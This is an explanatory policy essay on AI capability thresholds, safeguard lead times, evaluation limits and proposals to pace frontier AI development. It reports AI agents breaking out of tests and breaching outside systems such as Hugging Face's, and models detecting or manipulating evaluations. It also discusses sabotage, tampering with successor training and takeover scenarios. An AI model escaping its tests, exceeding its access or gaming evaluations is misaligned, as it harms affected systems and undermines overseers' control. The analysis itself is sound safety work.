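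| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI that has "extensive access to sensitive assets" and enough autonomy and cunning that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Publish reports on what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them |
| Automated research | AI could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Log and analyse all critical AI development work, and get an outside review |

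The misalignment threshold depends partly on how people use AI. A company could stay below it longer by not giving a capable model access to its most sensitive systems.

### Dangerous abilities before AGI

None of these thresholds mentions AGI. According to Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, a malicious expert could develop a new bioweapon with a model that is powerful in biology and mediocre at everything else. A model also doesn't need general intelligence to help with a large cyberattack or a dirty bomb. AI's abilities have developed unevenly so far, so the first society-wide harm may come from a system that exceeds people in one dangerous area.

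A government that planned to act only when AGI was near would therefore be waiting for the wrong event. Astra may have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity while forecasters still didn't expect AI to be able to beat top experts at virtually everything until 2027 or later. Its ability in that one area was enough to require new safeguards, although Astra is not a narrow system like a chess program.

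Transformer concedes that some risks, such as losing control of AI, do depend on AGI. This is probably true of a takeover by AI alone. But Anthropic's misalignment threshold requires only moderate autonomy combined with broad access, because a system well short of AGI could still tamper with the training of its successor. Some protection against takeover therefore has to be in place before AGI.

### Cases from 2026

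Several incidents in 2026 show that the categories of misalignment and misuse already have real examples. One of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) mentions a report Anthropic published in September on people misusing its Claude models for cyber operations, fraud and surveillance.

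The third case is clearly misuse, but the first two are harder to classify. OpenAI counts unauthorised access as misaligned behaviour, but Shah and colleagues would call a breach a mistake if the model didn't know that its developers would object. The agents that reached Hugging Face had broken out of OpenAI's tests, which suggests misalignment but doesn't prove it.

The incidents also revealed fixable weaknesses. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes extending monitoring to all such training for the company's more capable models.

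However, the incidents don't show that a catastrophe will follow. To take lasting control, an AI system would have to keep its access, resist being shut down and gain far more resources, and a single break-in demonstrates none of these abilities. Axios also reports that models are especially able to carry out attacks when companies lower their safeguards, so breaches during tests are a poor guide to how often released products will cause them. A criminal's use of Claude to commit fraud also doesn't show that Claude could help anyone make a pathogen.

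People who use these cases to draw conclusions about catastrophe have to add a forecast. Trent reports that Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents like those that hit Hugging Face could take over the internet within six to twelve months through a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Trent, a sceptic, regards such warnings as Anthropic's marketing. Whatever Amodei's motives, his warning depends on how fast these abilities improve, which the breaches alone can't establish.

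### Safeguards take time to build

The main objection to relying on capability thresholds is that a company may not have its safeguards ready when AI crosses one. To have them ready in time, someone has to estimate when AI will cross the threshold, which again means predicting dates.

OpenAI's experience supports this objection. In April 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI could not rule them out in Astra. By 18 August, it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run and had not yet moved much of its Astra work to sufficiently secure systems.

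Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and AI will cross the threshold that requires it in either 12 or 60 months. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps going when AI crosses the threshold.

| When work on the safeguard starts | Threshold in 12 months | Threshold in 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 months without protection | Ready 42 months early |
| In six months | 12 months without protection | Ready 36 months early |
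| When AI crosses the threshold | 18 months without protection | 18 months without protection |

Waiting for the threshold itself leaves an 18-month gap whichever date is right. Starting now is the safest choice, but the safeguard may be out of date by the time anyone needs it, and some safeguards are expensive to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

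The developer therefore needs an estimate, but a rough one may be enough. Suppose each month without protection does 10 million dollars of expected harm, and starting six months later saves 3 million. If the threshold is 12 months away, the delay adds six unprotected months, and so 60 million dollars of expected harm. The developer should start now if the chance that the threshold is 12 months away is above 3/60, or 5%. If Ruth puts that chance at 80% and Colin at 20%, they should both favour starting now, so they don't need to agree on the timeline to make this decision. If the delay saved 30 million instead, the chance would have to be above 50%, and they would disagree about whether to start.

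They also need to estimate only when AI will reach one ability. The safeguard takes 18 months to build, so before delaying it until their next review in six months, they have to ask whether AI could cross the threshold within the next 24 months. Their disagreement over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2045 may have little effect on their answer, and recent test results for that ability are more relevant.

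Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies a similar idea. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, meant to warn the company when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If AI improves faster than expected, Google may test more often or adjust the alert.

An alert helps a company only if the company uses the extra time to prepare. Google says it may wait until a model reaches a critical level to choose specific safeguards, because it can't always predict which ones will be suitable. Anthropic has also stopped giving detailed lists of safeguards for future models because it found them too rigid. This flexibility helps a company avoid building the wrong safeguards, but it could leave the company with 18 months of work to do after the alert.

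A company could do without the forecast by pausing at the threshold until its safeguard was ready. In the example above, starting work on the safeguard now and pausing at month 12 would mean a six-month delay with no unprotected use. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy promised to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready.

In February 2026, Anthropic separated the plans it will follow regardless of its competitors from the measures it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to taking the recommended measures if others don't. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. Without a reliable promise to stop, people need better forecasts,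 because a late safeguard then leaves them in danger until it is ready, rather than delaying development.

The claim that people need to forecast only one ability is weakest for automated research. Many people expect AGI soon because they expect AI to take over AI research soon, so asking Ruth and Colin whether this could happen within 24 months is close to asking them about AGI. They would still only need to agree that automated research was likely enough to prepare for, but they would be arguing about much the same evidence as in a debate about AGI.

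### What tests can miss

A threshold doesn't help if nobody notices when a model passes it. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year of testing and admitted that some evaluations had left out basic ways to get the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. But an outsider who stole or misused a model might work much harder to bring out its abilities. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

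The timing of a test matters too. Google requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and it also checks earlier versions during development. But an assessment tied to release could come too late for harm that starts inside a laboratory, as the breach of Hugging Face by an unreleased model shows.

Some thresholds are also hard to define. Anthropic wrote in its February report on Claude Opus 4.6 that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It chose to write sabotage risk reports for its later, stronger models without waiting to be certain that they had reached the threshold. In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

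Under the July version, a doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If compute and better algorithms together normally made training 9 times as effective in a year, they would have to make it 81 times as effective in a year to count as a doubling. AI also has to be a plausible major cause of the doubling, and the trend has to seem likely to speed up further. METR's November estimate for Anthropic would meet the first condition if it used the same baseline as the July version, but it was uncertain enough that two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the company had reached its own threshold.

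It therefore matters who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. A company that would lose months of work by declaring a threshold crossed has a reason to interpret unclear results in its own favour. Outside testers would reduce that problem, though they would still need good tests.

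### Harms with no clear threshold

Thresholds suit risks that depend on a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, much better than slow, systemic harms. Translators can lose work over several years as AI improves and more clients use it, without any model passing a test that shows the harm has begun. The same is true if people hand more and more decisions to AI.

SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, written for a conference on AI in Singapore, proposes setting warning signs for society, such as job losses, lawsuits and the spread of fake content, as well as for AI models. A government could, for instance, promise to raise unemployment benefits if employment in twenty exposed occupations fell by 10% within two years. Ruth and Colin could agree on this policy without settling on a date for AGI.

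But a fall in employment is already a harm, so this trigger comes later than a test of what a model can do. Officials would also have to work out how much of the fall AI caused. It may be unclear who should respond, because no single party is at fault and a company can't restore a whole profession by restricting its own model.

Companies also differ in which risks their frameworks cover. Google has a critical level for AI that could manipulate people on a large scale, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion risks outside the framework, to be covered by other rules. A risk without a threshold can still be serious, and anyone who set priorities from the companies' lists alone would tend to neglect the harms that are hardest to test for.

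### Amodei's waiting period

Another way to deal with lead time is to slow the arrival of new capabilities. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation. One would impose a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next generation. Another, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), would use capability thresholds to block training or release unless safety and security had improved to match.

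The waiting period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. It would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", so AI progress, rather than a calendar date, would trigger it. Amodei proposes it because he thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human intervention, but someone who doubts that forecast could still support the rule. If Colin is right that large improvements are rare, the rule will seldom apply and will impose little burden, whereas it will apply often if Ruth is right.

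An agency would have to define "significantly greater". Otherwise, a company could avoid the wait by training a series of models that were each only slightly better than the last. The agency would also have to distinguish work on AI's abilities from work on safety, though the two can overlap.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days rather than 14, and Reuters attributes the difference to the difficulty of balancing safety with pressure from investors (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, The Straits Times, 2026).

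Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day wait is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control and that progress stops during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days. Under the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which is at best just enough time to build the safeguard in the earlier example. The real gain would be smaller, since a company could continue its research with older models while it waited.

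Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's proposal a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first.

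Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. An agency choosing between waiting 60 days and waiting several years would need to judge who was right about alignment, and it could not learn that from a reliable date for AGI.
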